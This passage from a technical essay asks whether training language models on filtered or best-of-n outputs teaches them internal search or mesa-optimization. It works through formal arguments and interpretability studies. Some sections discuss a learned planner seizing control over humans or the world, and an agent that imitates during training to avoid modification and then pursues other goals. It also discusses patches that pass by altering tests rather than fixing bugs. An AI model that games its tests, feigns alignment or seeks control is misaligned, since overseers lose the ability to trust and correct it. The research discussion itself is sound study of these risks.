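Both considerations are weaker for real filters than they first appear. N is the number of problems whose solutions have nothing in common, but bugs have a lot in common, and the same missing check turns up in thousands of projects. The rule "write a patch that passes" is short only because the tests are stored elsewhere. To search with this rule, a network has to predict from the code whether a patch will pass, and the machinery for that prediction may be large. A network that has this machinery can also use it to guide a single attempt, without comparing candidate patches.

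The pressure to learn about the filter is also easy to estimate. On the selected outputs, an unmodified copy of the base policy has an excess loss equal to the divergence between the selected and base distributions. If one patch in eight passes, this is log 8, or about 2.1 nats per patch. A patch of 300 tokens at 0.4 nats each has a total loss of 120 nats, so perfect knowledge of the filter would reduce the loss by less than 2 percent. An idealized learner that weighs accuracy against description length would still benefit substantially from modeling the filter, because the reduction over 40,000 patches is 120,000 bits, enough to justify adding a 15-kilobyte program. But a set of heuristics might achieve most of the same reduction, in which case learning to search would lower the loss only slightly further.

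Several other conditions that Hubinger and colleagues list favour search in a distilled language model. Larger networks can represent more algorithms. A network that can store intermediate results has more time to complete a search, and a language model can store them in the text it writes. Predicting people may also require machinery for reasoning about optimization, which a network could reuse to optimize. A distilled policy inherits any such machinery from pretraining on human text.

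Search is less useful on narrow tasks, so a filter for positive film reviews should encourage it less than a filter for all kinds of programming. Penalties on running time also discourage search, because they favour heuristics computed during training. Hubinger and colleagues speculate that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. Distillation strictly limits running time by making the policy answer in one attempt, but it also encourages learned search. Best-of-n is a hand-written search that reduces the network's need to learn its own. When developers remove it, the network has to match its results alone.

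Gradient descent, the usual training method, also has to be able to reach a search algorithm through small improvements, and half a search algorithm may be useless. Recent work shows that this is possible in some settings. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn depth-first search from suitable step-by-step training data. In its construction, a network with k layers looks 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is five steps for five layers and 33 for eight. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) reports that models trained by ordinary next-token prediction can learn to plan without being shown the intermediate steps, but only to a limited depth. A network trained on accepted patches has easier ways to improve, because bug reports allow many greedy shortcuts of the kind that paper's tasks ruled out.

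Hubinger and colleagues wrote mainly about reinforcement learning. A more recent textbook, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), states that mesa-optimizers can arise whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, including one that predicts the next word. The theory does not require a score in the training signal, so it also covers imitation of filtered outputs.

Even if a distilled policy searches, it may not search for what the filter rewards. Working out how each option affects the real criterion takes computation, and training can reduce this work by giving the network a simpler objective that usually accompanies success. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a child who cares only about spreading its genes. Without a dislike of pain, the child would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Similarly, a network that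 writes patches might search for code that resembles accepted fixes, because that is much easier than estimating whether the code would pass an unseen test suite.

### Predicting someone who reasons

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Someone can write down the product of two large primes, followed by the primes, just by multiplying. A predictor that reads the product first has to factor it to predict the primes. A predictor of a scientific paper has to anticipate results that the scientists got by doing an experiment. Predicting exactly which mistake someone will make requires a detailed understanding of that person, even though the person makes it without trying.

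Selected outputs involve a similar asymmetry, because the filter evaluates a finished patch, while the distilled policy has to write the first line before the rest of the patch exists. For some tasks, this makes exact imitation computationally hard.

Critics in the comments pointed out that describing the training task does not describe the network it produces. Yudkowsky agreed that the language model GPT will not recover two large primes from their product and will do badly on those tokens. Another commenter remarked that almost every task, including chess and calculating digits of pi, leaves room to improve beyond human ability. Yudkowsky accepted this as the intended meaning, which makes the argument more modest. It shows that training keeps rewarding better prediction after a network reaches human level, but not how the network makes its predictions.

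Yudkowsky also argued, in a 2023 post on Twitter, that anything able to simulate a human doing mathematics or means-end reasoning must have that ability somewhere inside it. Cohen and Hutter add the step that would make this dangerous, in which the means-end reasoning discovers that it can best achieve its ends by gaining control over humans, and does so.

Cohen and Hutter object that computing a plan does not carry it out. A planning subroutine needs a goal, a set of available actions and a model of what those actions do. Given the goal of manufacturing computers and a keyboard connected to email and a bank account, it returns a list of keystrokes, but no computers get made until something types them. A network predicting a person uses the subroutine's result as information about that person. The plan would take effect by itself only if the available actions were changes to the memory of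 the computer running the subroutine, and imitating human planning does not require the network to solve that kind of problem. They also describe human planning as a bit lazy, so simulating it does not require a planner that uses every resource it could obtain.

This is a good reply to the idea that a planner with a separate goal takes over the network, but it is less relevant to whether a distilled policy searches for good outputs. If a patch-writing agent compares several patches internally and outputs the best one, the surrounding software applies that patch, so the plan is carried out. The network counts as a mesa-optimizer if it compared the patches by an internal objective, even if it has no goal beyond the patch it is writing.

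### Optimizing in order to imitate

In the 2022 exchange with Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning and agency, gave a reason to expect that sufficiently sophisticated imitators will imitate people to serve their own objectives.

Kosoy's argument treats a network as roughly a Bayesian learner that prefers simple hypotheses within a limit on computation. To imitate a person exactly, the learner needs a hypothesis that contains that person's brain. Larger networks may have room for such a hypothesis, but its description is very long, so it starts with a low probability. Because brains are not random, a reasoner that understood evolution and the wider world could infer many of their features instead of storing each one. In her theoretical framework, reasoning this good cannot be fully separated from pursuing goals, so the reasoner would have to be an agent.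 Beyond some level of sophistication, an agent that infers what people are like becomes a simpler hypothesis than a faithful copy of a person.

Kosoy could not name a concrete milestone for this level, but thought it very plausible that the language models of 2022 had not reached it. Another participant objected that simplicity was the wrong measure, since gradient descent is very simple but takes a long time to run. There are many simple ways to turn computation into optimization but few fast ones, so running time may better predict which algorithms a network can learn. Kosoy answered that a mesa-optimizer would add little to the considerable computation already needed to emulate a brain. Someone else noted that common training methods penalize complexity more than slowness, as long as the algorithm fits inside the network.

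The argument applies better to pretraining on human text than to filtered imitation. In best-of-n distillation, the data come from the base policy followed by a filter, and the distilled policy usually starts as a copy of the base policy, so the faithful hypothesis requires only an adjustment to what the network already contains. The argument is somewhat stronger when a small network learns from the selected outputs of a much more capable model that it could not fully reproduce.

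Cohen and Hutter address a related scenario, in which a subroutine takes control of the outside world to make its predictions more accurate. To choose actions, the subroutine needs beliefs about their consequences. Before any takeover, its actions have affected only the computation around it, and its task ends when that computation ends. A model limited to the computation explains everything the subroutine has observed and is simpler than a model that adds effects on the rest of the world. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the subroutine would not consider acting on the outside world.

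Cohen and Hutter also respond to the possibility that an agent inside the network imitates people during training only to avoid being modified, and pursues another goal afterwards. Such a network must contain a part that works out what a human would do. During training, the agent only approves that part's answer every time, which they say a rock could do. Training should therefore replace the agent with something constant or put its parameters to better use. They do not call this argument conclusive, because it depends on the architecture. It is also less persuasive against the kind of system Kosoy describes, in which the agent's own reasoning produces the prediction, so removing the agent would make the prediction worse.

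### When a program checks every answer

Cohen and Hutter restate Krueger's argument as a claim that "accomplish X optimally" is often simpler than "accomplish X as a human would". An imitator that sees people do X well might therefore learn to do it optimally, and the optimal way to do almost anything may involve taking control of everything relevant. They reply that a learner intelligent enough to plan its way to world domination should also be able to tell human planning from optimal planning. No human has ever planned optimally in that sense. Even if some actions in the data were optimal, a model of the whole dataset would need a clumsy rule that people act like people in most situations and like perfect optimizers in a few. The problem would return if every action in the data were optimal, so this part of the reply depends on their doubt that anyone could build such a dataset.

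Automatic checking weakens this last reply, because every patch that a pass-or-fail filter keeps has the highest possible score on the tests. The rule "best by this test" then fits every example across thousands of different prompts without special cases, so a learner biased toward simplicity is more likely to adopt it. Best-of-16 does not have this effect, because the outputs it selects still vary widely in score.

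But many patches can be "best by this test", and which of them appear in the data depends on the base policy, which produces some kinds far more often than others. Suppose that 98 percent of the kept patches repair the bug and 2 percent alter the tests. A hypothesis that treats both methods as equally likely has a log-likelihood about 0.6 nats per patch lower, on average, than one with the true proportions. Over 100 patches, this gives a likelihood ratio of more than 10^25 in favour of the true proportions. Such data support "pass in the ways the base policy usually passes" far more than "pass by any means available".

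However, the share of kept patches that alter the tests can change with the difficulty of the bug. Suppose the base policy alters the tests in 0.5 percent of its attempts and always passes when it does. On easy bugs, half of its honest repairs pass, so altered tests make up about 1 percent of the kept patches. On hard bugs, only one honest repair in 1,000 passes, so altered tests make up 83 percent. A learner trained on both kinds of bug sees the method change when honest repairs stop working. An agent that preferred honest repairs but cared most about passing would produce the same pattern. Much of this pattern is missing from the data when few patches are sampled per bug, and more of it appears as the number grows. With eight samples, fewer than 5 percent of the hard bugs yield any passing patch.

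Automatic checking supports the premise that the selection criterion is a simple summary of the data, and it sometimes gives reason to expect that the network will switch methods. It gives no reason to expect the network to pursue the criterion by means that the base policy never tried, because the network could only arrive at those by generalizing beyond everything in its training data.

### What this view predicts

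If Millidge is right, a network trained on best-of-16 winners should do no better than best-of-16. If the network has instead recovered the search without the 16-draw limit, then on some prompts it should find outputs that score higher than the best of 16 draws from the base policy normally would, including outputs the base policy would almost never write.

According to Hubinger and colleagues' formula, training on a wider range of problems with the same network and filter should make the network rely more on search. If the network learns only a direct mapping, the wider range should just make its heuristics cover each kind of problem less thoroughly. The recovered search should also use the same internal objective on very different prompts. If filtering created this search, the distilled policy should contain machinery that the base policy lacks.

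Two participants in an online debate about imitation learning disagreed over a more demanding test. Developers would train AlphaZero on chess up to grandmaster level, a rating of about 2500, and then train an ordinary network on data showing every stage of that improvement. The network would pass if it could then improve to a rating of 3500 without further changes to its parameters. One participant felt very strongly that it could not, because the process by which a player improves is harder to copy than the player's skill at one level. The other expected a future imitator to succeed if it could play about as many games as AlphaZero does.

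## What exact imitation of selected outputs requires a network to compute

A distilled policy generates its output one token at a time. To reproduce the selected distribution exactly, it must give each possible next token a probability equal to that token's share among selected outputs that begin with the same tokens. The base policy and the filter determine that share, so it is the same whether the network computes it by a learned mapping, by search or in some other way.

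### The pass probability

Take the model that writes patches, with a filter that keeps the patches that pass their tests. Let s be a partly written patch, a a possible next token, and s + a the partial patch with that token added. V(s) is the *pass probability*, the chance that the base policy would finish with a passing patch if it continued from s. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a among the passing patches that begin with s:

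P(a | s, pass) = P(a | s) × P(pass | s + a) / P(pass | s).

The first factor on the right is the base policy's own probability for the token, and the other two are pass probabilities, so

selected(a | s) = base(a | s) × V(s + a) / V(s).

Suppose that 20 percent of the continuations of a half-written patch would pass, and that adding a token which begins a check for missing data raises this to 40 percent. An exact imitator is twice as likely as the base policy to produce that token. Most tokens in a patch probably don't change the pass probability, and the imitator gives any such token its base probability. Multiplying the formula over all the tokens of a passing patch cancels every V except the first and the last and leaves 1/p, the factor for rejection-sampling fine-tuning. If one patch in eight passes, the ratios of imitator to base probability for the tokens of any passing patch multiply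 to 8, and a single token may account for nearly all of that increase.

Best-of-n has the same structure. Let w(y) be the factor by which selection multiplies the base probability of a finished output y, and redefine V(s) as the average of w over the base policy's continuations of s. Adding up base(y) × w(y) over every output that begins with s gives the probability that a selected output begins this way:

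selected(s) = base(s) × V(s).

Dividing this expression for s + a by the one for s gives the next-token formula again, except that V now ranges from 0 to n.

This V differs from an expected score. Suppose two openings for a summary are equally likely under the base policy. After the first, the summaries spread evenly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. After the second, half land in the bottom tenth and half in the top tenth. The average percentile is 50 in both cases, but under best-of-16 the average weight is about 0.0014 for the first opening and 4.1 for the second. An exact imitator therefore picks the second opening about 2,900 times as often as the first, while a network that tracked only average quality would pick them equally often.

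Exactly imitating filtered text requires some anticipation even when the filter bans a single word. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, discuss a filter that drops every text containing a word such as "malaria". Blocking the word only when it is about to appear satisfies the filter but gives the wrong distribution. Sentences about mosquitoes raising the risk of something are rarer in the filtered texts than in the unfiltered ones, because they often lead to the banned word.

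*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that every energy-based model of text has an equivalent next-token model. An energy-based model gives each complete text a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. Best-of-n distributions fit this description, as does the target of reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty. A pass/fail filter is the limiting case in which rejected texts score minus infinity. In the equivalent next-token model, a token's score is its immediate score plus a term, called the soft value in reinforcement learning, that sums over every possible continuation.

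Converting a next-token model into whole-text scores takes computation proportional to the length of the text, but the reverse takes computation that grows exponentially with the length. Supervised training avoids the explicit conversion because a next-token model with the lowest possible loss already includes the correct value term. Blondel and colleagues confirmed this on tiny models, with vocabularies and texts small enough for exact computation. They point out that their theorem assumes a model that can represent any function and training that finds the minimum loss. A real network has to estimate a value over all possible futures from the text so far.

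Researchers could calculate the pass probability V(s), relative to its value at the start, without looking inside an exact imitator. They would divide the distilled policy's probability for a partial output by the base policy's. This would not show that the network computes V separately, since it might compute the final probabilities directly. However, *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026), which defines the value of a partial answer in the same way, identifies neurons whose activity predicts that value.

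### A filter that a counter can reproduce

Let the base policy write four random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the filter keep the strings with at least three ones. Five of the 16 strings pass: 1111, 1110, 1101, 1011 and 0111. After a first 1, at least two of the other three bits must be ones, and half of the continuations meet this condition. After a first 0, all three must be ones, which happens one time in eight. The pass probability before the first bit is 5/16, so the exact imitator begins with 1 with probability

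0.5 × (1/2) / (5/16) = 0.8.

The same calculation gives the later steps.

| String so far | Pass probability | Exact imitator's chance of writing 1 next |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 5/16 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1/8 | 1 |
| 11 | 3/4 | 0.67 |
| 10 or 01 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 110, 101 or 011 | 1/2 | 1 |

These numbers depend only on how many bits remain and how many ones the string still needs. A network can match the selected distribution exactly by counting ones and looking up a probability, without ever representing or comparing complete strings. The method also works for much longer strings. With 1,000 bits and a minimum of 600 ones, there are more than 10^300 strings, but the network needs to distinguish only about half a million combinations of position and count. Each pass probability is the average of the two possible pass probabilities after the next bit.

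Every language model scores all possible next tokens at each step, including a base policy whose outputs nobody has filtered. Choosing between 0 and 1 could be described as comparing two candidates, but if this counted as search, all language models would search, and there would be no point in asking whether imitating filtered outputs teaches them to do it.

*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) describes such a shortcut for cases where a fixed amount of memory is enough both to run the base policy and to check the filter. The exact probabilities can then be computed efficiently by working backwards from the end of the output. Language models in general do not meet this condition, because their next token can depend on everything before it, and then even a trivial filter can be hard to imitate.

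In Pachet and Roy's construction, the base policy writes random bits that stand for a candidate solution to a logical formula. If the candidate is correct, the policy stops; otherwise it writes one more symbol and then stops. The filter checks only the length of the text, so the pass probability equals the fraction of candidates that solve the formula. Computing that probability exactly is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any such formula. This worst-case result concerns exact values, so it doesn't rule out good estimates for ordinary text, but it does mean that a filter's simplicity is a poor guide to how hard its results are to imitate.

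### A filter whose imitation requires solving the problem

Now suppose each prompt states a logical formula that exactly one of the 16 four-bit strings satisfies. For example, a formula might require that the first and second bits differ, the second and third are equal, the third and fourth differ, and at least one of the first and fourth is 1. Only 1001 satisfies it. If the base policy still writes random bits, it needs 16 attempts on average to find the right string, and best-of-16 finds it on 64 percent of prompts. The pass probability is 1/16 at the start, 1/8 after a correct first bit and 0 after a wrong one. An exact imitator of the passing strings writes the correct first bit every time, so it has to work out at least that bit from the formula before it writes anything.

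A network could find the correct string by testing all 16 four-bit strings in parallel, which would be internal search in the full sense. It could also deduce the string without testing any wrong ones. In the example, the first three conditions make the first and fourth bits equal, so the last condition makes both 1, and the two middle bits must then be 0. Both methods give the same answer, so the training target doesn't determine which one the network uses.

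With 40 variables there are about a trillion candidate strings, and no known method solves every long formula in time polynomial in its length. A forward pass takes polynomial time and the network needs one pass per bit of the answer, so an exact imitator would have to be such a method.

Kim and colleagues prove a theorem based on a similar idea. Their base policy writes a formula followed by a candidate solution, and the filter keeps the text if the candidate is correct. The selected texts therefore contain only formulas that have a solution. An exact imitator would give every other formula zero probability, so checking a formula's probability would show whether it has a solution. The theorem relies on the unproven assumption that P ≠ NP, which means that for some problems checking a solution is quick but finding one is not. Under that assumption, no next-token model that runs in polynomial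 time can match this distribution.

The proof depends on the difference between zero and a very small probability, and Kim and colleagues note that fine-tuning never reduces a probability to exactly zero. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives an example without this weakness. Like Yudkowsky's example, it concerns texts that state the product of two large random primes and then the primes. If no efficient method can factor these products, then for large enough numbers every efficient next-token model is at a statistical distance of at least 0.99, out of a maximum of 1, from the distribution of these texts.

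But filtering a base policy's guesses would hardly ever produce such texts. If a policy guesses at random on 40-variable formulas, 16 draws include the solution for about one prompt in 69 billion, and a pass/fail filter keeps nothing for the rest. The prompts on which exact imitation is hardest therefore contribute almost no training examples. When the filter regularly keeps something from a small batch, a few dozen draws from the base policy usually include a passing output, so brute force is feasible, at least for ordinary code running outside the network. Exact imitation can require much more computation if the selected outputs come from a stronger model or if someone builds the problems backwards from their solutions.

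### Repeated selection

Repeating the selection also makes exact imitation harder, because k perfectly copied rounds of best-of-n give the same score distribution as a single round of best-of-n^k. Let F be an output's score quantile under the original base policy, which is the probability that one draw scores no higher than that output. The best of n independent draws scores no higher with probability F^n, so F^n is the output's quantile under a policy that perfectly copies the winners. The best of n draws from that policy scores no higher with probability (F^n)^n = F^(n²), and after k rounds the exponent is n^k.

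Three rounds of imitating the best of 16 draws take 48 draws per prompt, but a single draw from the final network must match the best of 4,096 draws from the original base policy. Each round makes any given output at most 16 times as likely as it was under the previous policy. Sessa and colleagues recommend repeated small rounds partly because sampling directly from best-of-n takes too much computation when n is large.

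They also note that a large n makes the target more sensitive to errors in the estimated quantiles, and the same holds for a network's implicit estimates. Best-of-16 multiplies the probability of an output at the 99.9th percentile by a factor only 3 percent larger than for one at the 99.7th. With best-of-4,096, the factor is about 3,700 times as large for the better output. To imitate best-of-4,096, the network therefore has to distinguish between outputs that best-of-16 weights almost equally.

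In theory, ten perfect rounds of best-of-16 would turn random guessing into a policy that solves 63 percent of the 40-variable formulas in one attempt, because 16^10 equals the number of candidate strings. But the first round only raises the chance of success from about one in a trillion to 16 in a trillion, so any real dataset from that round would almost certainly contain no solved formula for the network to learn from. A graded score, such as the number of conditions that a string meets, would let selection favor better strings before any formula is solved.

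In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a network that perfectly imitates the outputs that passed the filter will pass every time, so a second round of filtering would keep everything and change nothing. If later rounds do improve the network, its earlier imitation was imperfect.

In *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a two-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions to school mathematics problems. Over four rounds, the share of test problems it solved in one attempt rose from 41.9 percent to 52.5, 56.0, 56.9 and 57.6 percent. The original model had solved 76 percent of these problems at least once in 20 attempts. If the trained model had exactly imitated the original model's correct solutions on the test problems too, it would have solved at least 76 percent of them in one attempt after a single round.

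### When training fails to teach lookahead

A network that has not learned to compute V may rely on rough signs of success, such as a patch that changes only a few lines. A second theorem by Kim and colleagues limits how often such an approximation can fail at a given loss. If the selected distribution has a divergence of D nats from the policy on some prompt, the policy passes with probability at least e^(−D). A divergence of 0.1 guarantees a pass rate of at least 90 percent. A policy that guesses at random on the four-bit formulas has a divergence of log 16, about 2.8 nats, and passes exactly one time in 16.

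The guarantee applies only to prompts on which the divergence is small. A network can memorize the right first token for each training prompt and guess on all the others. Its training loss will then be very low even though it has learned no lookahead.

This happened in a task that Bachmann and Nagarajan designed to need only an easy form of lookahead (*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, 2024). Several paths lead away from a central start node, and one ends at the goal. The prompt names the start and the goal and lists the connections in random order. The network has to write out the nodes of the correct path. Only the first step involves a choice, and tracing the path back from the goal settles it without comparing paths, because every node on the way has a single predecessor.

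The correct answers are what a filter would keep from a base policy that follows one of d paths at random, which would succeed with probability 1/d. The pass probability is 1 after the right first node and 0 after any other, so an exact imitator would always succeed. The trained networks fitted as many as 200,000 training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same kind they succeeded about 1/d of the time, no better than the base policy. Bachmann and Nagarajan found this with a small transformer trained from scratch, with the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and with Mamba, a network of a different design.

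Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute the failure to the way training presents the answer. When the network learns to predict a node, it is given the correct earlier nodes, so it can find most nodes by following one connection from the previous node. They call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. To check for the shortcut, they gave the trained networks a random first node. On most graphs, the networks almost always followed the path from that node to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

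Once a network has learned the shortcut, only the first node still provides a training signal for looking ahead. Predicting that node requires a chain of lookups, and one wrong lookup usually makes the prediction no better than a guess, so training does not reward small improvements. Writing the path backward from the goal removed the difficulty. Hiding the earlier correct nodes during training helped on some of the easier graphs, but *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this did not work consistently.

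Blondel and colleagues reply that the training objective's minimum includes the right lookahead, so they blame the difficulty of reaching that minimum rather than the objective itself. Later experiments fit this explanation. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports the same failure in eight-layer transformers. When the network also had to predict the order of later tokens, it perfectly solved graphs with five paths of length five. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports success rates close to 100 percent after also training the network to predict its own next internal state.

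Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, give the most detailed explanation. On graphs with two paths, ordinary next-token training stayed at 50 percent accuracy however much data they used. Training the network to predict the next two tokens reached 100 percent with 500,000 examples. Both networks wrote one token at a time when tested. For a simplified two-layer network, Huang and colleagues prove that some setting of the weights can look ahead by tracing the path back from the goal, but that ordinary training initially pushes the network away from that setting.

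They also tried branching graphs in which every step is a real choice and the shortcut does not work. Ordinary training began to teach planning on these graphs, and the results improved with more data and larger networks. Selected patches probably lie between these two cases, because some later lines follow almost automatically from earlier ones while others require a new decision. Pretraining may also have already taught a distilled policy some lookahead. GPT-2 Large failed despite its pretraining, but it is small and old by current standards.

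### Hidden computation and written reasoning

Noci, Bachmann and colleagues argue in *Thinking into the Future* that a single forward pass may provide too little computation for difficult tokens and prevents the model from exploring several continuations before committing to one. In the path-finding task, almost all of the difficulty is in predicting the first node. The network can do some of the work while it reads the prompt, but its number of layers limits how much.

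Networks trained in the ordinary way can perform far below what this limit allows. Huang and colleagues trained networks to write solutions to logical formulas without writing out their reasoning. Training to predict the next token gave 10.4 percent correct answers, while training to predict seven tokens at once gave 87.5 percent. The gain was much smaller, from 60.3 to 64.9 percent, on an arithmetic puzzle that required combining given numbers to reach a target. These networks had to work out much of the solution before writing the first token, but we cannot tell from the scores whether they compared candidates or used deduction.

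Written reasoning can remove much of the need for hidden lookahead. If developers filter and keep the whole text, V also refers to the whole text. Suppose a base policy lists all 16 strings in its reasoning, checks each against the formula and reports the one that works. Nearly every such text passes, so V stays close to 1 throughout, and the exact imitator is almost identical to the base policy. If developers delete the reasoning and train only on the final strings, the network has to reach the same answer without writing down any checks.

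Selection still affects written search when space is short. Suppose the text has room for only four different guesses, which the base policy makes at random. The right string is among them one time in four. In the texts that pass, it is equally likely to be any of the four guesses, so the first guess is right 25 percent of the time instead of the base policy's 6 percent. An exact imitator's first guess would have to be right just as often, and on new formulas the imitator could do this only by working out part of the answer before writing it. A network that cannot do this may copy the style of the search perfectly, but its guesses will be no better than the base policy's, and it will still fail on three formulas out of four.

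## Whether trained networks represent what was selected for

If a network imitated filtered outputs exactly, its next-token probabilities would reflect the probability of passing the filter, so a network that imitates them well might contain an estimate of that probability. Researchers have found signals of expected success inside several language models, but few of these models learned mainly from filtered outputs. Such a signal also might not represent the test that a particular filter applied, or affect which output the network writes.

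### Reading skill from chess networks

Chess-playing language models are an early example of networks that learned such a quantity without labels. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained small language models to predict the next character in the move lists of 16 million human games, which did not include the players' ratings. A linear probe on the larger network separated players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 69.3 percent on a network with random weights, so training accounts for only about 21 points of the accuracy.

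Karvonen then changed the network's activity by adding a vector that pointed from weak play toward strong play. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the network's win rate against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7 to 43.2 percent. From the normal starting position, adding the vector raised the win rate only from 69.6 to 72.3 percent, while subtracting it cut the rate to 11.9 percent. The network therefore used its estimate of skill when it chose moves.

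Nobody had filtered these games by quality. The network needed to estimate skill because strong and weak players make different moves, and it would have had much less reason to do so if the dataset had included only strong players. A distilled policy usually starts from a base policy that learned from both good and bad work, so it may inherit a representation of quality that training on filtered outputs only has to shift.

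In another chess network, probes found knowledge that did not always guide its moves. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied Maia-2, a network that predicts what move a human player of a given rating would make. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting but finds the best move at higher settings. Linear probes recovered 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, with an average accuracy of about 96 percent. This accuracy hardly changed between the lowest setting, where the network blundered, and the higher ones, and probes trained at one setting also worked at the others.

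Jiao and colleagues next froze the network except for its final layer, which turns internal activity into move probabilities, and trained that layer to output the best move. At the lowest ratings, accuracy on new positions rose from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. Amplifying internal features tied to the relevant concepts, without retraining, raised accuracy to 42.7 percent, compared with 16.3 percent when they amplified random features.

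Maia-2 originally learned from ordinary human moves, including mistakes. But the retraining resembles filtered imitation, because the final layer learned to reproduce moves selected for being best. The rest of the network was frozen, so the retraining could not have added a new internal measure of move quality or a new search. The final layer learned to make better use of what the network already computed, and a distilled policy could improve in the same way. However, Jiao and colleagues used only positions that Maia-2 could already solve at higher settings, so the result doesn't cover problems beyond the base policy's ability.

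### A signal of being on track

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a more general signal that tracks whether a language model's current approach is likely to succeed. They generated 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as "include a dash", and receives only +1 or −1 after each attempt. Another model wrote the player's turns, so the researchers could decide when the player would discover the criterion.

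They then ran Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter chat model, on these conversations and recorded its activity during the first paragraph after the discovery. The *value axis* is the average activity after the word or mark that satisfies the criterion, minus the average activity before it. Projecting the network's activity at a given point in the text onto this axis gives a number, its internal value at that point. On 25 new criteria, the internal value was higher after the satisfying word or mark than before it in more than 95 percent of comparisons. Position in the paragraph could also explain this difference, because the text after the word or mark always comes later, so tests outside the game are more informative.

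One such test used 455 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Jiang and colleagues sampled ten solutions per problem and looked for backtracking, which they identified by phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me reconsider". Solutions with backtracking had lower values on average, and the value fell sharply just before the model backtracked. The researchers then steered the model, which means they pushed its internal activity toward high or low value. It backtracked less often when steered toward high value and more often when steered toward low value. On programming problems, steering toward high value produced shorter solutions with fewer comments. The model therefore uses this signal, at least in determining whether it continues with its current approach.

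The axis is much less accurate as a measure of whether code works. Jiang and colleagues compared correct solutions to 225 programming problems with altered versions. In some, they renamed variables to single letters, which doesn't change whether a program passes its tests. Yet the axis separated the original solutions from the renamed ones more clearly than it separated working code from code with logical bugs. It seems to respond partly to how orderly the code looks. Appearance doesn't affect test results, so a network that relied on this signal alone would often misjudge which patches pass a filter that runs tests.

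Jiang and colleagues found that training after pretraining changes what the axis responds to. They ranked about 57,000 user requests by the axis's value just before the model's reply. In the highest quarter, 33 percent asked the model to extract information from a supplied text, compared with none in the lowest quarter. The pretrained version of the model showed no such trend. They did not determine whether the axis itself comes from pretraining or from later training.

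*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026) gives evidence for an earlier origin. Han and colleagues trained language models to navigate a maze whose rewards and punishments had no emotional associations. They extracted one vector for rewarded paths and another for punished paths, which pointed in nearly opposite directions. Steering with the punishment vector caused refusals, expressions of uncertainty and excessive backtracking in tasks unrelated to the maze. Steering also had these effects in models never trained on the maze. Han and colleagues conclude that the maze training drew on an existing representation of how well things are going relative to the model's goals.

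The effects largely persisted when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning, so this study is more relevant to distilled policies than most. An unfinished replication by davidafrica in *functional-wellbeing*, an online collection of models and data, suggests how the connection forms during training. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the vectors for reward and punishment were slightly aligned early in training, with a cosine similarity of 0.15. By the time the model had mastered the maze, the similarity was −0.86, meaning the vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. A Llama model that failed to master the maze ended at 0.09. With so few models, it is unclear whether the failure to learn the maze or the difference between model families explains the contrast.

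If this account is right, training on filtered outputs may link the filter's criterion to a general signal that the base policy already has. Finding this signal would show that the network distinguishes success from failure, but it would also appear in networks trained with very different filters.

### Predicting reward from internal states

Reinforcement learning gives a practical reason to look for expected reward inside a model. Many training methods compare each output's reward with the average reward expected on that prompt, and estimating this average usually takes many samples or a second large network. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear probe instead. The probe's inputs are the model's activity at the end of the prompt and at the end of its reasoning, and measures of how uncertain the model was about its tokens. It predicts the average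 reward of other outputs for the same prompt, so it cannot simply score the output its inputs came from.

On four models, the probe was competitive with a separately trained network as large as the model itself, and often more accurate. Two of the four were small models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on outputs from its larger R1 model, most of which had passed a check for correctness. These two are close to distilled policies in the sense used here. Choi and colleagues did not compare them with copies trained on unfiltered outputs, so their results do not show that the filter caused the probe's success. They also used the probe only as a tool for training, and did not test whether the model itself uses the information the probe detects when generating text.

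Their probe measures how hard a prompt is for the model, which is the part of the pass probability that exact imitation does not need. An exact imitator uses only the ratios V(s + a) / V(s), which would stay the same if every V on a prompt were halved. To imitate patches, for example, a network needs information about which continuation is more promising, but not about how hard the bug is. A network could therefore predict its success rate on each prompt very accurately and still lack information about which lines are better.

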